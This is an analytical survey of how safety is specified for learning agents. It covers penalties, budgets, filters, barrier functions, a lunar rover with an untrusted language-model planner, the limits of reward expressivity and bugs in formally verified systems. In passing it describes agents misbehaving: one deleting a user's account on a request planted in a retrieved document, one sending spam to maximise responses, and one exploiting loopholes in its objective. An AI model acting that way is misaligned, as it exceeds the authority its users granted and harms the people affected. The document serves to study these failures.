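Suppose a car can save 2 minutes by accepting an extra one-in-a-million risk of a fatal crash, and its cost function adds a penalty of a million minutes for such a crash. The expected penalty is 1 minute, so the car takes the risk. A penalty of more than 2 million minutes would deter it, but if the extra risk were one in a billion, the penalty would have to exceed 2 billion minutes. For any finite penalty of P minutes, the car will accept any extra risk below 2/P to save 2 minutes.

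Designers may want an agent to trade some risk for time. People accept tiny risks whenever they drive to the shops, and a penalty can be a reasonable way to state how much time a given risk is worth. But a penalty used this way lets the agent risk a fatal crash if doing so saves enough time, so it does not forbid such crashes, even if the designers meant it to.

A finite penalty can still be enough if there is a limit to how small the differences in risk can get. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, derive a formula for environments with chance events and no discounting, in which every episode ends in a goal or an unsafe state. Translated into costs, and leaving aside cases in which one step of the task costs more than the result, their penalty is

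(c_max − c_min) × D / C.

Here c_max and c_min are the highest and lowest costs of a single step. D is the longest expected time to the end of an episode. C, the controllability, is the smallest difference that a change of policy can make to the probability of avoiding an unsafe state. For the car, C would be at most one in a million, so the formula would multiply the other terms by at least a million.

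The paper's example is a short chain of states in which each step costs 1. One action moves the agent toward a goal two steps away, and the other moves it toward an unsafe state next to the start. Without chance events, reaching the goal costs 2, so the penalty has to exceed 2, which is exactly what the formula gives.

Now suppose that moves go wrong one time in ten. The formula gives a penalty of 2 / 0.8 = 2.5. With a penalty of P, heading towards the goal costs 1.9 + 0.1P and heading towards the unsafe state costs 0.21 + 0.9P. These are equal when P is about 2.11, so a penalty of 2.3 is enough to make the agent head for the goal. The formula gives a penalty that is large enough, but sometimes larger than necessary. Nangue Tasse and colleagues' own example thus contradicts their claim that 2.5 is an exact boundary below which the optimal policy is always unsafe.

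Even then, the agent that heads for the goal ends up in the unsafe state one time in ten. Nangue Tasse and colleagues call a policy safe if it makes the probability of reaching an unsafe state as low as possible. No policy can do better here, so this one counts as safe. People who hear that a robot is "provably safe" would probably expect a stronger guarantee.

Calculating C and D exactly requires examining every policy, so the paper's learning algorithm estimates the penalty from the highest and lowest values the agent has found so far. In a small grid with a patch of lava, penalties that were too small left the agent unsafe, and large ones slowed its learning. The algorithm chooses the size of the penalty without human help, but it applies the penalty only for states that the designers have labelled unsafe.

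If every available action carries some risk of disaster, an infinite penalty gives every action an infinite expected cost. The agent then cannot rank an action with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster above one with an even chance. Under a strict priority ordering, as in some designs for agents that accept correction, the agent would compare risks first and use task costs only to break ties. This restores the ranking, but the agent would then accept any delay to remove even the tiniest risk.

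### A budget for expected harm

A constrained Markov decision process keeps safety out of the task's cost altogether. It has a second cost function, k(s, a), for safety, and a budget d. The agent solves

minimise J(π) subject to K(π) ≤ d,

where K(π) is the expected discounted sum of the safety costs, just as J(π) is for the task. The guarantee is that the expected safety cost of any permitted policy stays within the budget, however much the agent could save on the task by exceeding it. The unsafe set enters through k, so a harm to which k gives a cost of zero uses up none of the budget.

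A budget on expected cost permits rare disasters. Take a delivery robot with a safety cost of 1 for scraping a wall, 1,000 for running somebody over, and a budget of 1 per trip (ignoring discounting). The robot may scrape a wall on every trip or run somebody over on one trip in a thousand, since both policies have an expected cost of 1 per trip. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues) criticises the formalism because an acceptable average guarantees little about any single run. Designers can set the budget to zero, which rules out every policy with any chance of a safety cost, but if every policy has some chance of one, no policy satisfies the constraint.

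A penalty can't always reproduce a budget either. In a simplified version of an example from Massiani and colleagues, an agent chooses once between doing nothing and an action that lowers its cost by 1 but causes a failure. The budget allows a failure probability of one in ten, so the best permitted policy takes the action with that probability. If the penalty for failing is below 1, the agent always takes the action, and if it is above 1, the agent never does. At exactly 1, the one-in-ten policy has the same expected total cost as every other policy, so the agent has no reason to prefer it.

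### Staying within the budget while learning

An agent that learns by trial and error may exceed its safety budget before it has found a good policy. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee that also covers the learning period. Its agent, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy, for example one trained in a simulator, and a world model that estimates its own uncertainty. Before each action, the agent adds the safety cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the further cost of taking the action and then switching to the cautious policy. It takes the action if the total is below the budget, and otherwise uses the cautious policy instead.

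They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected safety cost stays within the budget in every episode of learning, where δ is a small number chosen in advance. The proof assumes that:

- random disturbances are independent from step to step and follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution;
- the laws of motion, the reward and the safety cost all change gradually, at rates with known limits;
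- the laws of motion belong to a known class of functions, with a known limit on their complexity;
- the cautious policy keeps within the budget under every world model that the agent considers plausible at the start;
- the true laws of motion stay within the agent's range of uncertainty, with probability at least 1 − δ.

The agent improves by training in its world model, where an episode ends whenever the cautious policy would have to take over. The agent then receives only a pessimistic estimate of the reward the cautious policy would have obtained, so training favours safe behaviour that obtains more.

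Wendl and colleagues trained policies for five simulated tasks under slightly wrong laws of motion, then let SOOPER continue learning under the right ones. It stayed within the budget on all five. They also let it learn on a real remote-controlled race car, which made 60 decisions a second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five repetitions, SOOPER roughly doubled the cautious policy's reward and stayed within the budget. These good results don't verify the theorem's assumptions. The practical version estimated its uncertainty by comparing several neural networks and learned the safety cost from data.

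Wendl and colleagues argue that keeping safety separate from the reward prevents an agent from earning a high reward through harmful behaviour. This is true only of harms that the safety cost covers. Constraining the expected total cost also doesn't ensure that constraints hold with high probability at particular states, which they leave for future work.

### Blocking actions

Designers who want more than an acceptable average can block dangerous actions before the agent takes them. A shield does this using a simplified model of the system with a finite number of states, in which the unsafe set is a list of failure states. It blocks every action that could lead to a state from which, in the model, the agent has no sure way to avoid failure. If the model covers everything the real system can do and the agent starts in a safe state, the agent never fails.

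A safety filter does the same for the original system, which may have infinitely many states. Oh et al. define a perfect filter as one that replaces any action that could take the system out of the largest region in which a policy can keep it safe for ever, and leaves all other actions unchanged.

Engineers have worried that such a filter makes the agent worse at its task, for example because the agent keeps trying actions that the filter keeps replacing. Oh and colleagues prove that a perfect filter does not have this effect in the long run. The filter turns any policy the agent learns into a safe one and leaves safe policies unchanged, so the best result the agent can achieve through the filter is the best result any safe policy can achieve. An agent trained with the filter never fails during training, and any learning algorithm that would normally find the best policy will still find the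 best safe one. In tests on a standard set of simulated tasks, Oh and colleagues recorded no safety violations during training, and final performance matched or exceeded that of unfiltered agents.

The theorem compares the agent only with other safe agents. If the quickest route to the station goes through the ford, a filtered car will arrive later than an unfiltered one that gets across. The filter prevents the agent from trading safety for better performance on the task, because a blocked action stays blocked however much time it would save.

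The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists, that training starts inside the safe region, that the laws of motion don't change, and that rewards are bounded. It also requires the safe region to contain at least one state, which rules out many descriptions of the world. A Gaussian disturbance, as in SOOPER's proof, can push the system any distance in a single step. If it acts on every part of the state, and the failure states fill any region at all, no state is perfectly safe and no perfect filter exists. Oh and colleagues consider disturbances with a known maximum size. Before trusting either guarantee, we would have to decide whether the disturbances have a maximum size, which is hard to establish from data about ordinary days.

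Oh and colleagues use a function g to define failure. A state is a failure if g is negative, and the designers have to supply g. If the designers who forgot cyclists used a filter instead of a penalty, and their g was negative only when the car hit a pedestrian, a perfect filter for this g would have to let the car take route C.

An agent might be able to learn what is unsafe. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) trained a safety critic, a network that estimates the probability that an action will eventually lead to failure. They trained it in settings where failures did little harm, then used it to block actions above a chosen level of risk while the agent learned new tasks. This substantially reduced failures in simulated navigation, walking and object handling. Their motivation is sensible, because it is hard to list every combination of joint angles that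 will make a robot fall but easy to see that it has fallen.

The critic learned which actions lead to failure, but the researchers supplied the definition of failure. Their indicator gave each unsafe state a 1 and every other state a 0. Such an indicator is easy to write when the failure is a fall or a dropped object. It would be much harder to write for a system that gives medical advice, where people might not recognise a failure for years.

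### Control barrier functions

For machines that move continuously, engineers often build a filter from a control barrier function. This is a smooth function h of the state that is zero or positive inside a chosen safe region and negative outside it. Wherever h is zero, the machine must have an available control that stops h from falling. The filter adjusts the agent's controls as the machine nears the boundary, which guarantees that a machine that starts in the region stays in it.

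For the car approaching the ford, we can use

h = x − v²/16,

the distance to the water minus the stopping distance. At speed v, the distance x shrinks by v metres each second. Under full braking, the stopping distance also shrinks by v metres each second, so h stays constant. If h has fallen to zero, full braking is therefore just enough, and the car stops at the water's edge.

An error in either the world model or the unsafe set can make this proof useless. If the wet road halves the braking force, stopping from 80 kilometres an hour takes 62 metres. At 40 metres from the water, h is still 9, but the car can no longer stop in time. The water is also the only hazard included in h, so if a tree has fallen across the lane before the ford, the filter will let the car drive into it.

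Massiani and colleagues connect this method with penalties. If the penalty is large enough, and the best achievable value varies smoothly inside the viability kernel, then subtracting a suitable constant from that value gives a barrier function for the whole kernel. In practice, engineers usually choose a smaller, more cautious region, but it must be one the machine can stay in.

### A lunar rover with an untrusted planner

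A filter can be useful even if nobody trusts the agent it checks. In *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) simulated a rover that repairs equipment and delivers cargo at an uncrewed outpost near the Moon's south pole. The language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash proposed the rover's actions, and a separate program, the executor, decided whether to carry them out.

In one mission, a power unit has failed and the only spare module is faulty. Other units that are switched on contain working modules, but removing one ruins its connector, which the rover can't repair. Flight rules therefore require approval from Earth to remove one. Approval takes about five minutes to arrive, and Earth will soon drop below the horizon.

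The executor divides actions into reversible and irreversible ones, each with a list of preconditions. It records each relevant fact as true, false or undecided, using only trusted initial facts and sensor measurements, never the inventory or the language model's output. It allows a reversible action unless a precondition is recorded as false. It allows an irreversible action only if every precondition is recorded as true. If one is undecided, the executor first makes the quickest set of measurements that will settle it.

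Huang and colleagues prove that the executor never carries out an irreversible action with a false precondition, whatever the planner proposes and however wrong the inventory is. They mainly assume that actions change only the facts the designers listed as their effects, that any other changes show up in the equipment readings the executor checks before every action, and that measurements are true whenever they give a definite answer. The proof goes step by step. If the executor's record is correct now, and only correct measurements can alter it, it will still be correct before the next action.

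To test this, they ran simplified simulations with a search program as the planner. They corrupted its plans or the inventory, up to making every plan with an irreversible action faulty or every inventory entry false. In other trials, they violated the theorem's premise by making each sensor value wrong with a certain probability.

| Probability that a sensor value is wrong | Trials | Trials with a hazardous action |
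|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21,000 | 0 |
| 0.1% to 2% | 5,000 | 0 |
| 5% | 1,000 | 2 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 4 |

The theorem's premises held in the first row's trials, so a correct program had to produce the zero there. The guarantee weakened gradually when sensors were wrong, which is a more useful result. A wrong measurement causes a hazardous action only if it concerns a precondition of an irreversible action, and most do not.

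For comparison, Huang and colleagues tested a rule that allowed irreversible actions unless a precondition was known to be false. With true measurements, 7.4 to 8.3 per cent of trials led to a hazardous action, whatever the rate of planning faults. They replayed all 2,033 hazardous trials and found that the false precondition had not been checked in 1,405, a check had been inconclusive in 616, and the inventory was wrong in 12. The planning faults they had introduced deliberately caused none of the hazardous actions.

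The difference was greatest when Earth could refuse permission. In 28,000 trials of the mission with no usable spare, the executor never removed a module before receiving approval. In 27,999 trials, the comparison rule removed one before the reply arrived, and Earth would have refused in 14,169 of these.

Huang and colleagues also ran the language model with a detailed physical simulation of the rover. In 58 runs, it proposed 19 irreversible actions with an undecided precondition, and the researchers inserted another four. The executor held back all 23, and none of the runs contained a hazardous action. Under the comparison rule, 36 runs contained 21 such actions. The rover carried out all 21, and eight were hazardous. Observing no hazardous actions in 58 runs is still compatible with a true rate of about 5 per cent, so the theorem adds a good deal to the evidence if its premises hold.

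Of 5,537 sensor values in the detailed runs, 40 were wrong (0.72 per cent), well below the 2 per cent at which the simplified trials still showed no hazardous action. But error rates varied widely, and 3 of the 64 readings of whether the gripper held something were wrong (4.7 per cent). Errors in the simplified trials were also independent of one another, while on the Moon one long shadow could spoil several measurements at once. Huang and colleagues list low sunlight and correlated errors among the things to test next. The simplified trials also did not test the other half of the assumption, because the simulated world followed the same rules the designers had written down.

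Safety added time to the nine missions with faults, wrong records or other complications, where the median run lasted 991 seconds, compared with 801 under the comparison rule. Making a missing check usually took 5.7 seconds, but on one delivery the rover had to put its cargo down, read a label and pick the cargo up again, which took about eight minutes. The executor still completed 20 of 21 runs with unforeseen or successive faults, while the original prewritten procedures completed none.

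The runs also include a harm outside the stated unsafe set. The designers classed picking up and putting down objects as reversible at most locations, because the rover can normally undo them. But in five of the 58 runs, the rover left an item off any support, where it cannot pick it up, and the mission failed. None of these counts as a hazardous action, which the study defines as a listed irreversible action with a false precondition. Under the comparison rule, the rover handed over cargo at an occupied stand six times, and the cargo ended up on the ground. These six do count, because handing over cargo is on the list.

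Taking safety out of the cost worked as intended here, because the executor would block a forbidden removal however much mission time it saved. But the theorem covers only the actions and preconditions that the designers listed, and they had not listed dropping the cargo.

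## What a correct specification of safety would have to contain

The lunar rover's designers could easily have listed dropped cargo as an irreversible action, but they didn't think of it. This is a small example of the specification problem. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) defines specification as the task of conveying to a machine learning system exactly what its designers want it to do. This is fairly easy for some tasks, such as finding the squares of a picture that contain a traffic light, but for many others people struggle to express their intentions in precise mathematical language.

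### Ideal, design and revealed specifications

Rudner and Toner distinguish three levels of specification, using terms from a 2018 post by Ortega, Maini and colleagues on DeepMind's safety blog. The ideal specification is a hypothetical description that fully matches what the designers want, for example that a robot should move a mug to a certain place in a certain time without breaking it or anything else. The design specification is what they build into the system. For the mug, this could be a formula that encourages the robot to keep its distance from other objects and penalises it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong place. The revealed specification is what the robot does in use.

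This formula has no term for breaking the mug itself. A robot that dropped the mug from a metre above the right spot would be quick, accurate and well clear of other objects, so it would incur no penalty.

The theorem's first premise, the separation condition, concerns the gap between the ideal and the design specification. Bad predictions, failed optimisation and wrongly learned goals open a gap between the design and the revealed specification. Researchers call a match between the stated and intended objectives outer alignment, and a match between the stated objective and the one a trained system pursues inner alignment. DeepMind (2020) makes a similar distinction. It attributes agents' exploitation of loopholes in their objectives to the misspecified task rather than the learning algorithm, and concludes that building aligned agents requires reward design as well as algorithm design.

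The gap between ideal and revealed specifications is much older than machine learning. In *AI and safety*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Alexander (2018) points out that it also occurs outside software.

Researchers can study specification problems cleanly in a laboratory because they can write both the agent's objective and the intended one. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) gives each of its small test environments a performance function that the agent cannot see. The paper classes a safety problem as one of specification if this function differs from the agent's reward, and as one of robustness if the two match. Outside the laboratory, designers have no such function to compare with, and if they had one, they would use it as the cost function.

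Rudner and Toner define the ideal specification by what a system's designers want, so even matching it perfectly may not protect other people. They add that a system with a well-specified objective can still cause harm if its designers are malicious or indifferent.

### How much of this the theorem needs

The separation condition compares only the lowest-cost safe action with the lowest-cost unsafe one, so the theorem requires much less than the whole ideal specification. Designers can deliberately make the stated unsafe set too large. For example, if a factory robot stops whenever anything warm comes within two metres, its designers don't have to define injury, or even what counts as a person.

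A specification can forbid too much, since a machine that may only switch itself off is useless. Designers must forbid every unsafe action while allowing enough safe ones for the machine to do its job. This is much harder when safe and unsafe actions look alike.

They look very alike for agents that act through software. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, describe an agent that can delete user accounts and finds, in a retrieved document, a request to demonstrate the feature on user 7731. The same command would be fine if the user had authorised it. Li and Zhao locate the harm in the relation between the authority an action uses, auth(a), and the authority the user granted, A. An action oversteps when

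auth(a) ⊈ A,

that is, when it uses some authority outside the grant. Neither the grant nor the origin of the instruction appears in the command, so a rule that looks only at commands must either forbid every such deletion or permit this one. To do better, the designers have to put both facts into the state. Li and Zhao list expressing this authority for open-ended tasks among the open problems.

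The requirement also becomes stricter as the agent finds more actions. Suppose the self-driving car whose cost function ignores cyclists has an old map that omits route C. It takes route A, and the fault in its cost function causes no harm. With a better map, it finds route C and hits the cyclist, even though its cost function is the same.

So the weaker requirement helps a great deal with machines that have few actions and can stop without losing much. In 2021, Rudner and Toner wrote that the vast majority of machine learning systems performed narrow, well-defined tasks, and that specification problems were unlikely to cause major harm in simple, circumscribed applications. But the agents that Li and Zhao describe move money, delete records and send messages, and a generous safety zone would exclude most of their work.

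### Specification errors and prediction errors

*Towards Safe World Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), distinguishes two causes of unsafe behaviour that can look identical from outside. In a specification error, the hazard is missing from the reward, cost or constraint that the agent uses to evaluate plans. In a prediction error, the specification includes the hazard but the agent underestimates it. A car that strikes a cyclist may have had no penalty for doing so, or it may have had the right penalty but a world model that underestimated the risk, so the collision alone doesn't reveal whether the specification was wrong.

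Wang and colleagues trace each failure to the earliest point where something relevant to safety went wrong. They need records of what the agent observed, predicted, preferred and did, and they leave the cause unresolved when those records are missing. Identifying the cause matters for repairs because more driving data would help the second car but not the first.

The simplest specification error is leaving out a hazard, as in the cyclist and mug examples. The other errors are harder to notice because the specification already seems to include the hazard.

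Designers may specify a proxy for what they want. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that sends spam to maximise email responses. They classify this as goal misgeneralisation, but if the designers made the number of responses the objective, the agent learned the goal it was given and the fault is in the specification.

A specification can also include every harm and combine them wrongly. Suppose the operators of a dam want a program to release water safely, and it has two plans:

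| Plan | Chance of a flood | Damage if it floods | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release early | 5% | £10,000 to a field | £500 |
| Release late | 0.5% | £10 million to a village | £50,000 |

A rule that limits the chance of any flood to 1 per cent permits only the late release, while one that limits expected damage to £1,000 permits only the early release. Both rules are reasonable readings of "avoid flooding", and both use the same correct predictions. Wang and colleagues point out that limits on averages, limits on probabilities and rules for each individual run are not interchangeable, and that none is safest in every case.

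Another error is to measure harm over too short a period. A program that sets painkiller doses only to minimise a patient's pain over the next 24 hours gives no weight to dependence that develops over weeks. Rudner and Toner consider errors with delayed effects like this more worrying for policymakers than a simulated robot exploiting a bug, because ordinary tests don't reveal them.

A definition that works in one setting may fail in another. Syed and colleagues mention an agent that deletes active files because their names match "old". Matching those letters works well in a folder where people add the word to superseded drafts, but elsewhere the agent would delete a file called "threshold_settings". More careful wording would fix this case, but *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) suggests that some intentions have no simple, crisp formalisation and that a system may have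 to learn them from data. People can often recognise what they cannot define, so their judgements can supply that data. Rudner and Toner describe a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from hundreds of human judgements about which of two videos looked more like one. A system that learns from examples may still be wrong about situations they do not cover, so the 2018 paper lists as an assumption that a system can learn intentions accurately.

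The last kind of error remains even if everybody knows what they want. Suppose a video platform has to publish or remove footage of an atrocity. The families of the dead consider publication unacceptable, and the people gathering evidence for a trial consider removal unacceptable. If the unsafe set contains every action that either group rejects, no safe action is left and the theorem's second premise fails. If it contains only actions that both groups reject, it is empty. The designers could add a third action, such as a restricted archive, or decide whose objection counts, but a more precise definition of harm wouldn't resolve the conflict.

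### Whether a correct cost function always exists

Better designers might avoid most of these mistakes, but a cost function of the usual form cannot express some requirements, however carefully they write it. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer who wants a learning agent to do a task and knows which policies she would accept. She looks for a reward function that makes every acceptable policy optimal and every other policy worse. The function must be Markov, meaning that it depends only on the present state and action, and perhaps the next state. The paper proves that in some environments no such function exists.

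Their simplest interesting case has two states and two actions, and we can turn it into a safety problem. A tank has two outlet valves. If both are shut the tank bursts, and if both are open the room below floods, so exactly one must be open. The agent sets the first valve and then the second, and its state records only which valve it is about to set. With c₁ and c₂ for the costs of the two choices, the total cost of opening the first valve and shutting the second is

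J(open, shut) = c₁(open) + γ c₂(shut).

Writing out all four policies in this way shows that

J(open, shut) + J(shut, open) = J(open, open) + J(shut, shut),

because the same four terms appear on both sides. Suppose Alice makes both acceptable policies optimal, each with the lowest possible cost m. The left side is then 2m, so the right side is too. Neither unacceptable policy can cost less than m, so both cost exactly m. The cost function has made a burst tank and a flooded room optimal as well.

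The safety theorem can still apply, because its condition is weaker than Alice's. It requires only that one safe policy cost less than all the unsafe ones. If Alice assigns a cost of 1 to shutting the first valve and 1 to opening the second, opening the first and shutting the second costs 0 and every other policy costs more. The agent will never use the other acceptable policy, but it will be safe. More generally, whenever some safe policy depends only on the state and doesn't randomise, a cost of 1 for every departure from it will satisfy the separation condition. However, anyone who can write this cost function already knows a safe policy, so they have little need for an agent to find one.

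Randomised policies are a more serious obstacle. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) points out that no Markov reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy. The expected cost of a random choice is an average of the costs of its options, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them. If a security patrol is safe only when burglars cannot predict its route, every fixed route is unsafe, but some fixed route always has an expected cost no higher than that of the random choice. No cost function of this form can therefore satisfy the separation condition.

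Designers can often avoid such limits by changing the formal description. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) notes that the limits found by Abel and colleagues apply to rewards defined over the same states as the task. If the state also records how the agent set the first valve, Alice can assign a cost of 1 to setting the second valve the same way and 0 otherwise, which makes both acceptable policies optimal.

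She could also use more than one cost, an approach that *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) studies. If one cost counts open valves and another counts shut valves, a limit of 1 on each rules out both disasters, as long as the agent doesn't randomise. An agent that flips a coin at each valve opens one and shuts one on average, so it stays within both limits even though it bursts the tank or floods the room half the time.

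Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that, for a finite environment, either constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists. It runs in polynomial time, so the work grows manageably with the size of the problem. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies, 200 per setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward. Random sets are probably not much like the tasks people care about, so the proportion without a suitable reward doesn't carry over to those tasks.

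The algorithm takes the acceptable policies as its input, so it doesn't help designers who are unsure which policies are acceptable. It also needs a description of the environment. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, so the designer has to know which environment the agent will work in.

### Requirements about the whole future

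Many safety requirements, such as "always avoid obstacles", apply to all future time. Engineers write these in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators for "always", "eventually" and "until". Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, ask when designers can translate such a requirement into a reward without knowing the environment's transition probabilities. The translation should ensure that any policy that maximises the reward also maximises the probability of meeting the requirement.

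They prove that this is impossible in general for discounted rewards, even if the reward can depend on the entire history. Their proof covers the requirement to eventually reach a goal, and they note that it adapts easily to the requirement to stay safe.

To see the difficulty, take a pump that must never fail and can run in two modes. Mode A fails at once with probability 1 per cent and otherwise runs for ever. Mode B fails with probability one in 10,000 at every step, so it is certain to fail eventually. The chance of never failing is 99 per cent for A and zero for B. With a penalty of P for failure and γ = 0.9, the expected costs are

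A: 0.01P

B: 0.0001P / (1 − 0.9 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.001P.

The agent chooses B whatever the size of the penalty. Raising γ to 0.9999 increases B's cost to about 0.5P, and the agent switches to A. But if B's failure rate is really one in ten million, its cost is back to about 0.001P and the agent returns to B. For any fixed γ below 1, a low enough failure rate makes the agent choose B, and by assumption the designers don't know the rate.

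But if a step lasts a minute, B's last version runs for 19 years on average before failing, and many owners would prefer that to a 1 per cent chance of failure today. Requiring that the agent never fail was wrong for these owners, and the discounted cost was closer to what they meant.

Designers who do mean "never" can use the long-run average cost instead. They assign a cost of 0 to every step before the first failure and 1 to every step after it. This requires remembering whether a failure has happened. Over an endless run, the average cost equals the probability of ever failing, which is 0.01 for A and 1 for B. Alur and colleagues prove that this kind of translation works for every requirement to avoid or reach certain states.

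Alur and colleagues prove that no single reward rule with a finite memory can capture, in every environment, the requirement that an agent keep inspecting the pump for ever. One inspection every million steps meets this requirement, but earns almost the same long-run average reward as never inspecting. They leave open whether designers could capture the requirement with a rule fitted to each environment's states and actions.

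Even experts make mistakes in these translations. Sadigh and colleagues proposed one in 2014, and Hahn and colleagues found counterexamples to it in 2019, according to *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023). Later methods add adjustable parameters and are exactly correct only in a limit that the parameters never reach, so the paper treats them as proxies for the original requirement.

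A correct translation may still be impossible to learn reliably. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) considers learning algorithms that must find a nearly optimal policy, with high probability, from a number of samples that doesn't depend on the unknown probabilities. It proves that such an algorithm exists for a requirement if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to settle whether the agent has met it. "Never fail" doesn't meet this condition, because a failure can always come later. If a pump fails on average once in 100 million steps, a test of a million steps has a 99 per cent chance of showing no failure, and the agent then can't tell the pump from one that never fails. "Do not fail in the first 10,000 steps" meets the condition, but it permits a failure on the next step.

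### Prohibitions that escape these limits

Simple prohibitions avoid nearly all of this. According to *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, a set of policies is exactly the set of optimal policies for some reward if and only if it contains all the policies that take only permitted actions, with at least one action permitted in each state. "Never take action X in state s" has this form. If taking X in s has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, every policy that obeys the rule has a total cost of 0, and every policy with any chance of breaking it has a higher cost. This holds for any transition probabilities and any γ above 0, so Alice doesn't need to know where Bob will work.

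The rule "never enter state s" is just as easy to specify if some policy is certain to avoid s, because only such policies have an expected penalty of zero. The pump was difficult because both of its modes carried some risk. Designers who combine a prohibition with a task still need a large enough penalty or a filter that blocks the action.

The main obstacle to a safety guarantee is therefore seldom that no correct cost function exists. The car's designers could have written a penalty of 1,000 for striking a cyclist as an ordinary Markov cost, but they left it out because they forgot about cyclists.

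### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification, which is checking whether a system meets the formal statement of what it should do, from validation, which is checking whether that statement expresses what people meant. A theorem prover can help with verification, and can even settle it for a mathematical model of the system, but it can't settle whether the formal statement expresses what people meant.

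For example, two towns could buy the same delivery robot with the same specification and the same proof, where the specification does not mention noise. People in the first town don't mind a robot under their windows at three in the morning, but people in the second find it unacceptable. The specification is therefore right only for the first town. Since the formulas are the same in both towns, no proof from them could show whether the specification is right for a given town.

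The designers could write a second formula that describes what the second town wants and prove that the robot satisfies it. This is worth doing, but somebody then has to judge whether the formula matches what the town means. Wang and colleagues similarly concede that their framework for analysing safety cannot resolve an underspecified safety objective.

People can gather evidence about a specification even when they can't prove it correct, so validation is more than guesswork and the proofs still have some value. They can ask those affected to review the specification, check that it forbids the accidents already on record, and test the machine where failures do little harm. Rudner and Toner note that the behaviour of a deployed system may also expose errors in the design specification. Formal tools can reveal consequences of a specification that its designers never noticed. For example,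 when the algorithm of Abel and colleagues shows that no reward fits Alice's description of the task, she learns that she has to change the description.

The theorem also shows which actions to examine first. Suppose reviewers have confirmed that an action with cost c is safe. An agent that minimises cost will never take an action that costs more than c, so they only need to examine the actions that cost c or less. If all of these are safe, the separation condition holds. With estimation errors of up to e and a search shortfall of h, they have to examine every action that costs up to c + 2e + h. For the self-driving car, route A is safe and has a cost of 12. Only route C has a lower cost, so it is the only other route reviewers need to examine, and they would see the cyclist at once.

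This is much better than reviewing actions at random, because a cost-minimising agent doesn't choose at random. But the list of actions that score lower on the cost function may be far too long for people to read, and it changes with every new situation. The reviewers also have to recognise the harm in the predictions they see. Doctors who reviewed the painkiller program's predictions for the next 24 hours would see patients in less pain and no sign of dependence.

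## Cases in which the stated requirement was met and the intended one was not

Formally verified software is a good source of evidence on how often formal statements miss what people meant. Its developers write a specification, and a computer checks a proof that the program meets it. Mistakes in the reasoning are therefore unlikely, so any remaining failures should come mostly from the premises.

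Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, searched for bugs in three such systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of data on several servers, and the copies have to stay consistent even if a server crashes. The researchers read the code and specifications, and tested the systems with a tool that duplicated network packets, changed their order and interrupted writes to disk. They spent more than eight months looking for errors in the protocols, the rules by which the servers coordinate, and found none, but they found 16 bugs elsewhere.

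| Where the bug was | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | It did not require each request to take effect only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool reported success after the prover had crashed |
| Layer between the verified code and the network or disk | 11 | The network could duplicate packets, but the verified algorithm assumed a reliable one |

The 11 bugs in the connecting layer all involved a false assumption about the program's surroundings, so they resemble errors in an agent's world model. In Chapar, for example, an old update that arrived twice could overwrite a newer one, so a user could see a reply without the message it answered. One of Verdi's bugs was in a function that its tools had generated from verified code. The function ran out of memory when a server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, and the proof did not cover memory use.

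Nine of these 11 bugs made servers crash or hang. The developers of Verdi and Chapar had not tried to prove that their servers would keep responding. A crashed server never gives a wrong answer, so it satisfies a specification that forbids only wrong answers. Fonseca and colleagues classified each bug by the component at fault, but many of the crashes could also be counted as omissions from the specification, which would make specification failures far more than 2 of the 16.

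### A requirement that the programmers met anyway

Neither of the two bugs in the specifications had caused a wrong result. One was in IronFleet, whose specification didn't require that a duplicated request take effect only once, although its code ensured this. The researchers changed seven lines to switch off this protection, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers confirmed the omission but did not consider it a bug, because they understood linearizability, the property they had proved, not to include this requirement. They added a comment to the code saying so. The other bug was in one of Chapar's example applications, where a check tested the wrong variable and could never fail.

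Fonseca and colleagues point out that a verified component fails only if the programmers make an error in the code and a gap in the specification or the verifier hides it. This protection comes from programmers writing the code with their own understanding of what it is for. An agent that derives its actions from a cost function lacks this protection. If the cost function omits a harm, no programmer has separately written the agent's actions with that harm in mind.

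The researchers also examined a year of bug reports from four unverified systems in real use. Of 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. The researchers warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems were much larger and had many more users. But they found no protocol bugs in the verified programs, which suggests that the proofs worked for the parts they covered. Three research prototypes are too few to give a general rate of specification errors, and the study could have missed some of these errors.

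One way to look for missing requirements is to break a program deliberately and see whether it still passes verification. A tool that made random changes to IronFleet's code rediscovered the gap in IronFleet's specification this way. It took an average of 18 attempts when starting from one function, 377 from another and 8,015 from a third. The method works only if the programmers have already written code for the missing requirement, because otherwise there is no code to break.

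### Specifications written by language models

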